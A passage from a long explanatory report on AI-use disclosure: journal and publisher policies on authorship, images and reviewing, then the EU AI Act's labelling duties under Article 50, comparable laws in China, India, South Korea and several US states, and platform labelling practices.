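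The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) describes a three-round consultation intended to replace this patchwork. It began in December 2025 with questions about what the research community needs. COPE and the publishers' association STM support it. A shared standard could fairly easily settle where the statement goes and what it contains, but agreeing on the threshold for disclosure will be harder, for the reasons Brandt's case shows.

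### Images

Researchers may usually use AI for text if they disclose it, but disclosure is not enough for many images, because a scientific image can be evidence. If a model has altered a microscope picture, saying so in the caption doesn't restore the original observation. *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026), Elsevier's summary for authors, distinguishes a diagram of a concept from an image that represents research evidence.

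Brandt might want three pictures. The first is a flow chart of how she narrowed 2,140 studies to 31. Elsevier lets her make it with AI if she says so in both the caption and the general declaration, and Springer Nature does not count flow charts as images under its restrictions. The second is a plot of the results. Elsevier allows AI here only if the plot comes directly from the data by a reproducible method, which she must describe in the methods section. The third is a graphical abstract, a picture summarizing the paper, that shows a teenager asleep at a desk. Elsevier bars general-purpose image generators for this and directs authors to dedicated scientific illustration tools.

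The publishers differ more over scientific illustrations. Elsevier permits AI for schematic drawings of concepts, while Springer Nature generally does not allow generative AI for scientific diagrams. Elsevier bars AI tools from adjusting even the brightness or contrast of primary research images, but Springer Nature's guidance allows such adjustments if they do not obscure the original information. Wiley prohibits AI-edited photographs, according to infoDOCKET. ICMJE has no comparable list and asks authors to describe AI-generated figures in the methods section.

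### If the statement is missing

Failing to disclose AI use can lead to correction, rejection or retraction of a paper. ICMJE warns that nondisclosure may require corrective action and, in some circumstances, may count as misconduct. Library Learning Space (2025) reports that COPE's 2025 retraction guidelines tell journals to retract work when they identify misrepresentation, which includes undisclosed AI use. ICLR said it could reject papers without review for breaking its 2026 policies, which cover uses from improving grammar to drafting whole sections. Elsevier names no penalty for a missing declaration, though it says that fabricated references may lead to rejection.

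Springer Nature's colour table marks two uses of AI as red, or forbidden: having a language model generate "core research reasoning without disclosure" and presenting AI-generated hypotheses or conclusions as human work. Because both definitions include a failure to disclose, it is unclear whether an author may let a model produce the core reasoning and disclose it. The table seems to allow this, but one of the publisher's core principles is that AI must not determine conclusions.

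Severe penalties are a problem when the threshold for disclosure is vague. An author who interprets "general editing" broadly and an author who hides an AI-generated discussion section have both failed to disclose. COPE's wording is about misrepresentation, so editors can presumably treat the two cases differently, but the first author can't be sure of that. ICMJE advises editors to ask authors about AI use to find omissions, though it warns that some may not admit to it.

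Researchers must also disclose AI use when they review papers. Elsevier asks reviewers to state in their reports which AI tool they used and why, except for spelling and grammar checks. It also tells them not to upload the manuscript. Springer Nature asks reviewers to disclose AI use too, but it may accept limited use of manuscript content in secure or institutionally approved tools.

Publishers set looser disclosure rules for themselves than for authors. Some Springer Nature journals use in-house AI tools to help write summary points and plain-language summaries, which an author or editor then checks. The publisher promises to declare its use of AI on an individual article only when that use is substantive and goes beyond such extras. Brandt would have to declare that a model had corrected her prose, but the journal could print an AI-drafted summary of her findings above her article without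 a notice.

### Why AI cannot be an author

On authorship the journals and publishers agree. ICMJE sets four conditions in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, and an author must meet all of them:

- a substantial contribution to the design of the work or to its data and analysis
- drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
- final approval of the version for publication
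- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about its accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved

The model that screened Brandt's abstracts and wrote her script arguably meets the first condition for authorship, and a model that drafts a paper arguably meets the second. ICMJE excludes both because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. COPE adds that an AI system is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare whether it has a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. Elsevier also requires that an author be able to approve the final version and agree to its submission. Agents4Science deliberately made an exception by requiring AI first authors.

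COPE therefore holds human authors liable for any breach of publication ethics in material that an AI tool produced, so Brandt could not blame the model for a plagiarised paragraph.

The philosopher Neil Levy has challenged the reasoning. As Mirończuk summarises his objection, journals accept humans as authors in very large collaborations even though often none of them can answer for the whole paper, so that inability cannot be what disqualifies an AI.

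ICMJE's wording mostly avoids this problem because it does not require each author to be able to explain everything. A geneticist on a paper with 200 authors may not understand the statistics, but she can agree to make sure that questions about them are resolved, and ICMJE expects her to know which colleague is responsible for them. Her university could dismiss her if she lied about the data, but a model can't face any comparable penalty.

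Levy considers the option of requiring only local responsibility, meaning responsibility for one's own contribution. Mirończuk adopts this option and argues that AI fails even the local test, since a model cannot understand, justify or defend a claim. This argument seems weaker than the one from accountability, which doesn't depend on whether models understand their claims. Current models can often give a correct and detailed defence of an analysis they have run, and philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to understanding.

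### Is disclosure enough?

If a model cannot be responsible for a paper, only its human authors can be. In an October 2026 article, Mirończuk argued that disclosure rules give readers no grounds for thinking that they are. Journals require authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but in his view this is only a formality if they lack authorial warrant, the ability to understand and defend their claims. Brandt could file a complete and honest declaration and still be unable to explain the weighting in her script.

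The evidence that people lose understanding when they rely on AI is indirect. Mirończuk cites a randomised study in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did worse on a test 45 days later than students who used traditional methods. He says such studies provide little direct evidence about experienced scientists.

He wants researchers to ask themselves questions while they work, such as whether they can justify their choice of method, instead of filling in a longer form. He also wants supervisors to train students to answer these questions. When a journal asks for a declaration about responsibility, he wants authors to confirm that they followed practices their field considers sound, instead of only listing what they delegated.

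The best reply is that anyone who wants to test an author's understanding needs the disclosure first, even though disclosure was never meant to prove understanding. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote the script can ask about the weighting. Mirończuk's alternative declaration would also be harder to check than the one it replaces. Investigators can in principle compare a tool, a date and a prompt with the author's records, but they can do much less to check a statement that she followed good practice. Authors may also sign such a statement in good faith and be wrong. Mirończuk himself cites Messeri and Crockett's warning about "illusions of understanding", in which researchers who work with AI believe they understand more than they do.

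Mirończuk concedes that disclosure is useful for documenting methods, that a dishonest author could sign the declaration he proposes as easily as any other, and that nobody has yet tested his proposals.

I think Mirończuk has the stronger argument here, though a defender of disclosure might reply that journals have always trusted authors to understand their work, even when a colleague ran the statistics. A journal can ask a human statistician why they chose a weighting, but if a model chose it, the only person to ask may be Brandt, who approved the result without understanding it. The phrase "take full responsibility" in Elsevier's template would be true of her in the sense that she would take the blame, but a reader would be wrong to infer that she could explain the analysis.

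Reviewers can ask Brandt the question in their reports, but she can have a model write her answers too. Mirończuk suggests questioning authors live, without AI, as one way to test what they understand. A university can do that at a thesis defence, but a conference with thousands of submissions would struggle to do it for more than a few.

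## When does European law require a label?

Brandt's journal can require a declaration because she wants to publish there, but no editor can require one from a company that posts AI-written articles on its own website. The European Union has therefore made disclosure a legal duty for some AI content. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires deployers to disclose AI's role in deepfakes and in text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Most AI content falls into neither group. For example, a company can publish an AI-generated fantasy novel without a visible label.

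The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) came out on 20 July, 13 days before the duty began. According to the law firm Reed Smith, many deployers had waited for the final text before choosing an approach, particularly because earlier drafts treated so much content as a deepfake. The guidelines contain dozens of worked examples but are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

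### Who has to label

The law is meant to reduce misinformation, but it leaves a large gap because the duty to label falls on deployers, who by definition use AI professionally. Someone who makes a fake video of a politician and posts it on social media in a personal capacity doesn't have to label it, and the Commission gives a nearly identical example. The platform that shows the video doesn't have to label it either, so the only sign that it was made with AI may be the toolmaker's hidden mark.

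Whether a use of AI counts as personal or professional depends partly on money, so an influencer who regularly earns something from her channel counts as a professional. A company that orders an advertisement from an agency is not a deployer if it lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI. Businesses outside the EU have to label content if they foresee people using it in the EU, and posting a deepfake on the open internet meets that condition. Police and prosecutors are exempt where the law authorises them to use AI against crime.

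### Images, audio and video

The deployer has to determine whether a picture, recording or video is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as content that AI has made or altered, that resembles something "existing" (such as a person, a place or an event), and that someone could wrongly take for authentic or true.

The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, because an invented witness can deceive people as effectively as a copy of a real one. A realistic portrait of a woman who never lived can therefore be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot. This reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, and a deployer facing a fine could reasonably contest it in court.

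Whether content falsely appears authentic depends on where people will see it and what they expect there, not on the deployer's intentions. If the audience is likely to include children or elderly people, content that would fool only them may still be a deepfake. The Commission does not count as a deepfake a science programme in which the presenter walks through real mountains while an AI-manipulated background shows the glaciers retreating. In advertising, a real car in front of a generated landscape is usually not a deepfake, but a generated picture that makes the product look better than it is would be.

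News photographs get stricter treatment. The Commission says that removing a passer-by or adjusting the light may be too minor to matter, but warns that substantial AI editing of the background in journalistic images can mislead. The widened photograph of the council meeting is probably a deepfake, because the invented spectators are plausible people at a real event. Checking it carefully would not exempt the picture editor from labelling it, because the exemption for reviewed content covers only text. She could avoid the label by running the narrow original.

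A deepfake that is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work still needs a disclosure, but the deployer may make it in a way that does not spoil the work. For example, a cinema could print the disclosure on the ticket for a film with an actor who has been digitally made to look younger. Because the work must "evidently" be of this kind, the audience must be able to recognise it as such, and the ordinary rule applies to anything that is both informative and creative.

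### Text

Text has to pass three tests before the duty applies, and the Commission sets a low bar for each:

1. **Published.** A fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. Private letters and a company's internal network do not count.
2. **Informs the public.** It is meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts.
3. **On a matter of public interest.** This includes politics, public services, justice, health, the environment and consumer safety, plus any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might publicly debate.

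The third test excludes very little journalism. It covers an article on a lifestyle website about how diets affect a disease, and also a listed company's report to investors. It does not cover an ordinary product description, unless the description makes claims about matters such as health or sustainability. The first test excludes a chatbot's summary of the council's vote for one user who asked, because nobody has published it, but a newspaper that puts the same sentences on its website may have to label them.

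The exemption for reviewed text then depends on two conditions: human review or editorial control, and editorial responsibility.

The Commission understands human review to mean that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and exercises that power. A written policy promising review is not enough, and neither is a quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content.

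A grammar check doesn't count as review because it can't find the factual errors that make unreviewed AI text risky. "The council voted 14 to 9 to close the pool" is grammatical even if the vote was 12 to 11. The Commission applies the same reasoning when one AI system writes an article, another edits it and a person then corrects the grammar.

The exemption also lapses if a publisher uses AI to make a substantive change after an editor has signed off, because nobody has reviewed the version that readers see. This could easily catch a newsroom by surprise. For example, an editor might approve the swimming pool story at six o'clock, and a program might rewrite the opening at seven to attract more readers. The editor's name would still be on the page, even though she hadn't reviewed the new opening.

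The translated edition raises the same problem, because the program translates the story after the editor has approved the original. An unreviewed translation may need a label, so the newspaper would be safest if someone who reads both languages checked it.

For the second condition, the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be easy to find. A website may put these details in its terms and conditions, but the Commission doesn't consider a label clear if it appears only in terms of use that people rarely read.

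### Four of the Commission's examples

Suppose a journalist writes about a town council's decision, and AI generates a summary for the newspaper's website. The summary is published, gives facts and concerns local politics, so it passes all three tests even though a human wrote the article. It needs a label unless an editor has exercised editorial control over the summary itself. If software produces the summary after the editor has approved the article, as could happen on many websites, her approval does not cover it.

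A self-published book on climate change needs a label if it is generated by AI and sold through an e-commerce platform without review by a competent person, because its subject is plainly of public interest. The publisher could avoid the label by having the book properly reviewed and taking responsibility for it. Reading it himself would not be enough if he knows nothing about climate science, because he couldn't tell a sound claim from a plausible mistake.

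If a meteorological institute posts an AI-generated message about a coming storm and the precautions people should take, the labelling rule covers it because it concerns public safety. In a separate example, the Commission exempts safety warnings that a public official approves before they go out under the agency's responsibility. Given what the Commission says about cursory approval, the official presumably has to compare the message with the forecast. If nobody has time for that, the institute can add the label.

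If someone uses AI to alter an image so that it shows a real politician in a scene that makes fun of his policies, the result is a deepfake, because it resembles an existing person and could look authentic. A discreet disclosure is enough if the picture is evidently satirical. If the joke is too subtle for the audience to recognise, the ordinary disclosure rule applies. The Commission contrasts this example with an image that shows celebrities doing things they never did and has no satirical or fictional purpose.

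### How and where the label appears

Article 50(5) requires the disclosure to be clear, distinguishable and accessible, and to reach each person no later than their first exposure to the content. A notice at the start of a live broadcast does not inform viewers who join later, so the broadcaster should repeat it where possible.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* turns the AI Act's labelling requirements into instructions for signatories. Readers should recognise the label without clicking on anything. On a picture, it might go in the top right corner. Videos should show it at the beginning, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. Audio deepfakes should open with a short spoken notice. For text, the label goes near the headline or at the top, and publishers may label only the part that AI wrote. Deployers can use a platform's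 own labelling tool if the result meets the Act's requirements.

The Code is less clear about creative works. It still calls for disclosure at first exposure, but its examples of suitable places include end credits, which would tell viewers about a deepfake only after they had watched the film.

The Code comes with three free icons, all showing the letters "AI". The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains when to use each.

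| Icon | When to use it | The Commission's examples |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" alone | AI had a part in making a deepfake or published text, or the deployer adds its own wording | A deepfake video with the words "voices generated with" before the icon |
| "AI" with "generated" | AI made everything, with no human-created elements or editorial control apart from the prompt | A news summary; a fully generated video of a politician |
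| "AI" with "modified" | AI changed part of something that a person had made | A real photograph into which AI has put a politician's face; an empty flat that AI has furnished |

The council photograph would take the "modified" icon. If the newspaper can't claim the exemption, choosing an icon for the article is harder. "Generated" would be wrong because the reporter reworked the chatbot's draft, and "modified" describes the reverse process, in which AI changes a person's work. That leaves the plain "AI" icon, which gives readers the least information. In the Commission's user tests, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included a word such as "modified".

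Deployers can design their own label instead of using an official icon, and using an official icon does not by itself prove compliance. The Slovenian regulator AKOS also distinguishes the binding duty to label from the voluntary icons.

### What signing the Code brings

The Code is voluntary. Six independent experts drafted it between September 2025 and June 2026, and the Commission published it on 10 June. One section covers machine-readable marking by providers, and the other labelling by deployers. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission found the Code adequate for meeting the Act's requirements on 8 July, and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, agreed the next day. The 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a separate document for companies that develop those models.

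The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that an organisation signing a section of the Code must accept all the commitments in it. In return, the authorities focus on whether the organisation is following the Code, and may reduce a fine if it is. Organisations that do not sign must show by other means that they comply. They may have to compare their own measures with the Code point by point, and can expect more requests for information. However, the law firm Philip Lee notes that, under the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

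Signatories must also review any substantiated report that a label is missing or wrong, and correct any breach "without undue delay". The Code sets no deadline in days. It only encourages signatories to provide a channel for such reports, so a reader who spots the invented spectators may have to find a contact address.

By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed, and roughly half of them were small and recent companies, according to the European Commission. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed the providers' section. Companies such as Bulgari, Getty Images, Iberdrola and Lufthansa signed the deployers' section. By 18 November the total had risen to 266, and 219 of them had signed the deployers' section.

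Few of those 219 are well-known news organisations. The list includes several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, such as 15min, Delfi and Dimokratia.gr, but none of Europe's largest newspapers. One likely reason is that publishers who review their text have little to label. The Code also lets media companies that already follow editorial standards rely on their existing procedures, so signing would change little for them.

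### Fines and enforcement

A deployer that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A regional newspaper with a turnover of €8 million would risk a fine of up to €240,000, while a company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk up to €1.5 billion. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate and whether the company cooperated.

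National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), they can also order a company to correct or withdraw an AI system, generally within 15 working days. That power seems better suited to toolmakers than to publishers, since withdrawing a chatbot would not affect an article already online.

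No fine under Article 50(4) appears to have become public by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so the absence of fines doesn't show that deployers are complying. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement of the Act as a whole. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society groups were urging European leaders to support full enforcement. Neither report is specifically about labels.

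Deployers do not have to label deepfakes that they made before 2 August 2026. For text, the requirement depends on the date of publication, so an unreviewed article that AI wrote in July 2026 needed a label if it was published in September.

### Is the editorial exemption a good bargain?

The exemption gives publishers a reason to check AI text. A newspaper that doesn't want an "AI" icon above its council report has to pay someone to verify the vote and the quotations, and accept legal responsibility for the result. Readers probably gain more from that than from a label, because an editor with the minutes can correct the figure of 14 to 9 if it is wrong, while a label would only show that a chatbot wrote it. If the law required a label on every article that involved AI, careful publishers would carry the same icon as websites that check nothing.

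Currently, a label on text should mean that nobody properly checked the text or that nobody takes responsibility for it. A reader who knew the law could treat the label as a warning, even though the Code describes labels as information about where content came from, not about whether to trust it. The warning isn't reliable, because a cautious publisher may also label articles it has reviewed.

The exemption leaves readers unable to tell how an unlabelled text was produced. A reader of the swimming pool story cannot know whether a journalist wrote it, a chatbot wrote it and an editor checked it, or a chatbot wrote it and the newspaper is breaking the law. How much that matters for accuracy depends on how well the editor checked. Some people also want to know for reasons unrelated to accuracy, for example because they would rather pay for reporting by humans, and the exemption allows newspapers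 not to tell them.

A more practical weakness is that outsiders can hardly verify the review. Signatories without established editorial procedures must name the person responsible and describe how they review texts, but the Code explicitly does not require them to document each review. An authority could still catch the worst cases. If a website with one editor publishes 400 AI-written articles in an eight-hour day, the editor has an average of 72 seconds for each, which is not enough to check the facts. But if a normally staffed newspaper falsely claims to have reviewed a single article, the authority may have nothing to examine except the errors in the text.

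Requiring such records would add work in small newsrooms, and journalists have good reason to resist officials who ask how a particular story came about. The Code states that the review commitment must not affect editorial independence or the protection of sources. But a log that recorded only who reviewed each text and when would reveal very little about sources, and an authority could compare the time of review with the time of the AI's last change.

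## What do other governments, platforms and newsrooms require?

China requires someone who posts a fake video of a politician for private reasons to label it, but the EU does not. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require anyone who publishes AI-generated content on an online platform to declare it, and give separate duties to the platform and the company behind the AI tool. Other governments mostly regulate one of these parties. India's rules apply mainly to platforms and South Korea's to AI companies, while three American states have passed laws for advertisers.

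Two of the laws in the table, Pennsylvania's and California's law on advertisements, are not yet in force.

| Law and date of effect | Who must act | Content covered | What they must provide | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, labelling measures, 1 September 2025 | Toolmakers, platforms, app stores and users | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Visible notice where the public could be confused, plus hidden metadata | None of its own; regulators apply other laws |
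| South Korea, AI Basic Act, 22 January 2026 | Companies that offer AI products or services | Output of generative AI, with a stricter rule for realistic sound, images and video | Notice that the service uses AI, and a label on its output | Fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| India, amended IT Rules, 20 February 2026 | Platforms and toolmakers | Realistic audio and visual content, but not text | Prominent label, plus permanent metadata where possible | Loss of legal protection for what users post |
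| New York, advertising law, 9 June 2026 | Whoever makes the advertisement and knows about the performer | Advertisements with an invented, lifelike person, except audio | Conspicuous disclosure | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
| California, AI Transparency Act, from 2 August 2026 | AI developers with over a million monthly users; large platforms from 2027 | Images, video and audio | Hidden mark and a free detection tool; a visible label is optional | $5,000 per violation per day |
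| Pennsylvania, advertising law, 21 December 2026 | Advertisers | Advertisements in which AI content gives a false impression of the product, except text alone | Statement that AI generated or modified content in the advertisement | Up to $3,000, plus legal costs |
| California, advertising law, 1 January 2027 | Whoever creates the advertisement and has it published | Advertisements with an invented person or voice in a prominent role | Disclosure close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" | Civil penalties of up to $2,500 under existing advertising law |

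### How a label reaches the screen in China

The toolmaker must act first, by writing its name or code and a reference number into the file's metadata and adding a visible notice where the public might otherwise be confused. The condition about public confusion comes from earlier rules on synthetic media, as ocpl explains in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. A national standard sets the format of the notice. According to Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content*, the notice can be the letters "AI" in the text or a signal in the audio.

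When somebody uploads the file, the platform checks the metadata and chooses one of three notices:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the notice tells viewers that it is.
- If the metadata contains no such mark but the user declares the content, the notice tells viewers that it might be AI-generated.
- If the user declares nothing but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

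This is more informative than a single label because viewers can tell roughly how good the evidence is. Oddly, a video that its creator declares was made with AI gets a notice that it "might" be AI-generated, presumably because the platform can't confirm the declaration.

Users can also ask the toolmaker for a file without a visible notice. The toolmaker may provide one if its service agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. It must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The authorities could presumably use those logs to identify who made an unlabelled picture. The EU's hidden marks are not meant to identify the maker.

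China's labelling rules are weakest for AI-generated content that has no metadata and that nobody declares. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* summarises an official's explanation that the government left detection optional to keep costs manageable. A platform that doesn't look for traces of AI may therefore show such content without any notice.

### Rules for platforms and AI companies

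India announced its labelling rules on 10 February 2026 and gave companies ten days to prepare, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. As DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026) describes them, the rules require companies that offer tools for creating or spreading synthetic content to label it. They cover audio and visual material that AI or another algorithm has made or changed to seem real. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) lists several exclusions, including routine good-faith edits and changes that improve accessibility.

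The government's first draft required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture. The final version only requires it to be "prominent", which gives designers more freedom but is harder to enforce because people will disagree about what counts as prominent. A platform that breaks the rules may lose its safe harbour, the legal protection that normally stops people from suing it over what its users post. For a large platform, that could cost far more than any fine in the table.

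South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that offer AI products and services to label the output. Film studios, advertisers and others who only use these products have no duty to label under the Act. If the output is a realistic image, recording or video, users must be able to recognise the label clearly. As in Europe, an artistic work can carry its label in a way that does not spoil the work. Before the Act took effect, the government said it would hold off on fines for at least a year.

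California's AI Transparency Act also places its first duties on the companies that make AI tools, but mainly requires hidden marks. *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), from the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists what the mark must convey where feasible: the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. From early 2027 large platforms must show users this information, and from 2028 new cameras sold in the state must by default mark what they record. If the swimming pool photographer used such a camera, a reader could in principle check whether the original file came from it. The law does not cover text, so it would not require a mark showing that a chatbot drafted the article.

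### Three states' laws on advertisements

New York was the first American state to require labels on advertisements with a "synthetic performer", meaning a lifelike figure who is not recognisable as any real person. A digital copy of a famous actor falls outside this definition and is covered by other laws. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) covers figures made with generative AI "or a software algorithm". Read literally, that could include a computer-animated person made without AI. ABC News' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026) reports that the state's broadcasters still worried that the definition was too broad after legislators had added several exemptions.

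California's governor signed a similar law, SB 1050, on 16 September 2026. Its text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) reproduces, sets no starting date, so the law takes effect by default on 1 January 2027. It covers synthetic voices, which New York's law leaves out, but only performers who appear "prominently". A figure who merely reacts to the sales message counts as prominent, so the word narrows the law less than it seems to.

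One of the two label wordings the law suggests, "no human performer is depicted", would be false in an advertisement that shows a real actor next to an invented one. A television station or website has to take down an advertisement only after being served with a court order against the advertisement. Jablon and Malouf (2026), in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, warn companies that a label that satisfies one state may not satisfy the other.

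Pennsylvania's law focuses on the product rather than the performer. Advertisers must disclose AI content if it creates a false impression about the "nature, origin or authenticity" of what they are selling (Stanciuc, *Pennsylvania AI ads law*, 2026). Governor Josh Shapiro described the law much more broadly, saying that any advertisement in the state that uses AI would have to make that crystal clear (WHYY, *Pa. is taking aim at 'AI slop' in advertisements*, 2026).

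WHYY also reports that people in Philadelphia have criticised local restaurants for allegedly advertising with AI pictures of food. Suppose a restaurant advertises a burger with an AI picture. On one reading of the law, the picture creates a false impression simply because customers take it for a photograph of the real burger. On another, the restaurant needs a label only if the burger it serves looks worse than the one in the picture.

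Loeb & Loeb's *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (2026) sets out both readings and finds a problem with the narrower one. An advertisement that misrepresents a product is probably illegal already, and an AI label would not make it legal. One senator complained during the debate that the bill "does not tell us false as compared to what", but neither chamber changed the wording.

### One advertisement under three laws

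Suppose a company makes a video advertisement for a pillow. A photorealistic, AI-generated woman wakes up, stretches and says she hasn't slept this well in years. The pillow is real and looks the way it does in the shop.

New York requires a company to disclose conspicuously that a performer in its advertisement is synthetic, but only if the company has "actual knowledge" of this. If an agency made the advertisement and never mentioned AI, the company lacks that knowledge. A television station that airs the advertisement has no duty to disclose. McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law does not prescribe any wording or define "conspicuously", so the company has to guess how large the notice should be. The penalty for a first violation is $1,000, which is very little for a national brand.

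In China, the toolmaker, the company and the platform must all disclose that the video is AI-generated, whether or not the woman is selling anything. The toolmaker adds the metadata and, because viewers could easily take the woman for a real person, a visible notice. The company declares the video as AI-generated when it uploads it, and the platform then adds its own notice. Nobody may maliciously remove any of these labels.

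In Pennsylvania the video may not need a label, because viewers get an accurate impression of the pillow. The woman's claim about her sleep is harder to judge. Viewers might wrongly believe that she is a satisfied customer, but it is debatable whether that is a false impression about the pillow's "nature, origin or authenticity". If the company had used AI to make the pillow look thicker, the video would need a label, and even with one, customers could sue over the thickness.

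### Does a compulsory label burden speech?

American advertisers say these laws restrict their freedom of expression. According to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026), the industry argued that California's law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech". The US Constitution protects advertising, though less strongly than political speech, and forcing a company to say something may violate that protection. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertisements if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. California's legislature evidently had this test in mind when it declared in the law that the label is "a purely factual commercial disclosure" and is necessary to prevent deception.

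A coalition led by the technology trade group TechNet objects that the label is compulsory even when the advertisement deceives nobody. Its examples include blurry AI-generated figures in the background and a synthetic hand that accurately models a product. In TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2026), the coalition argues that labels on harmless advertisements dilute the ones that matter, and that spoken disclosures use up scarce radio airtime.

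Legislators addressed some of these objections by limiting the law to realistic and prominent performers, dropping a rigid rule about the label's length and position, and exempting accessibility features such as audio descriptions. The blurry background figures probably no longer need a label, but the hand might still need one.

They made no concessions on enforcement. TechNet wanted a 30-day period to correct mistakes and a $25,000 cap on penalties, because it feared that a court could count every showing of an advertisement as a separate violation. At $2,500 per violation, a thousand showings would cost $2.5 million. But only people who have lost money can bring private lawsuits, and the Assembly committee's analysis predicts that public prosecutors will bring nearly all the cases.

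Supporters of these laws want to protect both consumers and jobs. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which sponsored California's bill, argues that people "deserve to know who is selling to them". Senator Angelique Ashby, who also sponsored the bill, said that undisclosed synthetic performers threaten the state's entertainment workforce. According to the justification for New York's bill, quoted by the law firm MSK, unmarked synthetic performers make it harder to separate fact from fiction. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, called an earlier version of California's bill "a useful step" towards solving a real problem.

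The argument about jobs fits poorly with the constitutional defence. The state describes the label as a neutral fact, while the union hopes it will give advertisers and consumers "a clear choice" about replacing human performers. If an advertiser hires an actor to avoid the label, the union gets what it wanted, but the advertiser can argue in court that the label is not neutral.

TechNet's main amendment would not have been a good solution, however. It would have required a label only if the performer was likely to deceive people about an important feature of the product. Like Pennsylvania's similar law, it would have applied mostly to advertisements that are already illegal. The woman in the pillow video deceives people about whether anyone has slept well on the pillow, and a label saying that she does not exist is directly relevant to that.

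### What platforms ask creators to declare

Platforms had their own labels before most of these laws existed, and apply them to ordinary posts as well as advertisements. *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) traces the first advertising rules to elections. In September 2023, Google announced that election advertisers would have to disclose synthetic depictions of real people or events.

YouTube asks creators to declare realistic content that is "altered or synthetic". According to Rijo, this became mandatory in May 2025. When YouTube announced the policy in March 2024, its examples of content to declare included making a real person appear to say something they never said. It exempted beauty filters, obvious fantasy and AI help with scripts. For most videos, the label went in the expanded description, where many viewers would never see it. For sensitive topics such as health, elections and news,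 YouTube put a more prominent label on the video itself.

TikTok introduced a label for creators to put on AI-generated content in September 2023. In May 2024 it became the first video platform to read Content Credentials, a form of signed metadata, and use them to label imported content automatically. Automatic labelling helps when a creator forgets to disclose the use of AI or conceals it, but it fails if someone has stripped the metadata from the file.

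Automatic labels can mislead even when the metadata is accurate. In May 2024 Meta began to add a "Made with AI" label to pictures whose metadata indicated the use of AI. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. The metadata was correct, since AI had changed some pixels, but readers took the label to mean that the whole picture was artificial. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July, and in September, for content that AI had only edited, it moved the label into a menu.

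The widened photograph of the council meeting would cause the same problem. A platform can tell from the mark that an AI tool edited the picture, but not whether the tool removed dust or added two rows of spectators. Moving the label for edited pictures into a menu spares photographers who only removed dust from a prominent AI label, but it also hides the label on the picture with added spectators.

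Google now asks advertisers to state whether their material is synthetic, and automatically flags material made with its own AI tools. In two of Google's programming interfaces, an advertiser that has answered cannot change the answer back to blank. The public can see the answer in a panel called "How this ad was made", which Google added to its advertising menus in July 2026. People have to open the menu to find it, whereas the European code of practice calls for labels that people can recognise without clicking. Audits have tested whether platforms reliably apply the labels they promise.

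### Books and games

Amazon and Steam both ask sellers whether they used AI, but they treated the answers differently when they introduced their rules. In September 2023 Amazon began to ask authors publishing through its Kindle service whether a book contained AI-generated text, images or translations. Text that an AI tool created counted as AI-generated even if the author edited it heavily. Authors who wrote a book themselves and used AI to edit it did not have to say so. Amazon could use the answers to police its store, but it did not show them to customers.

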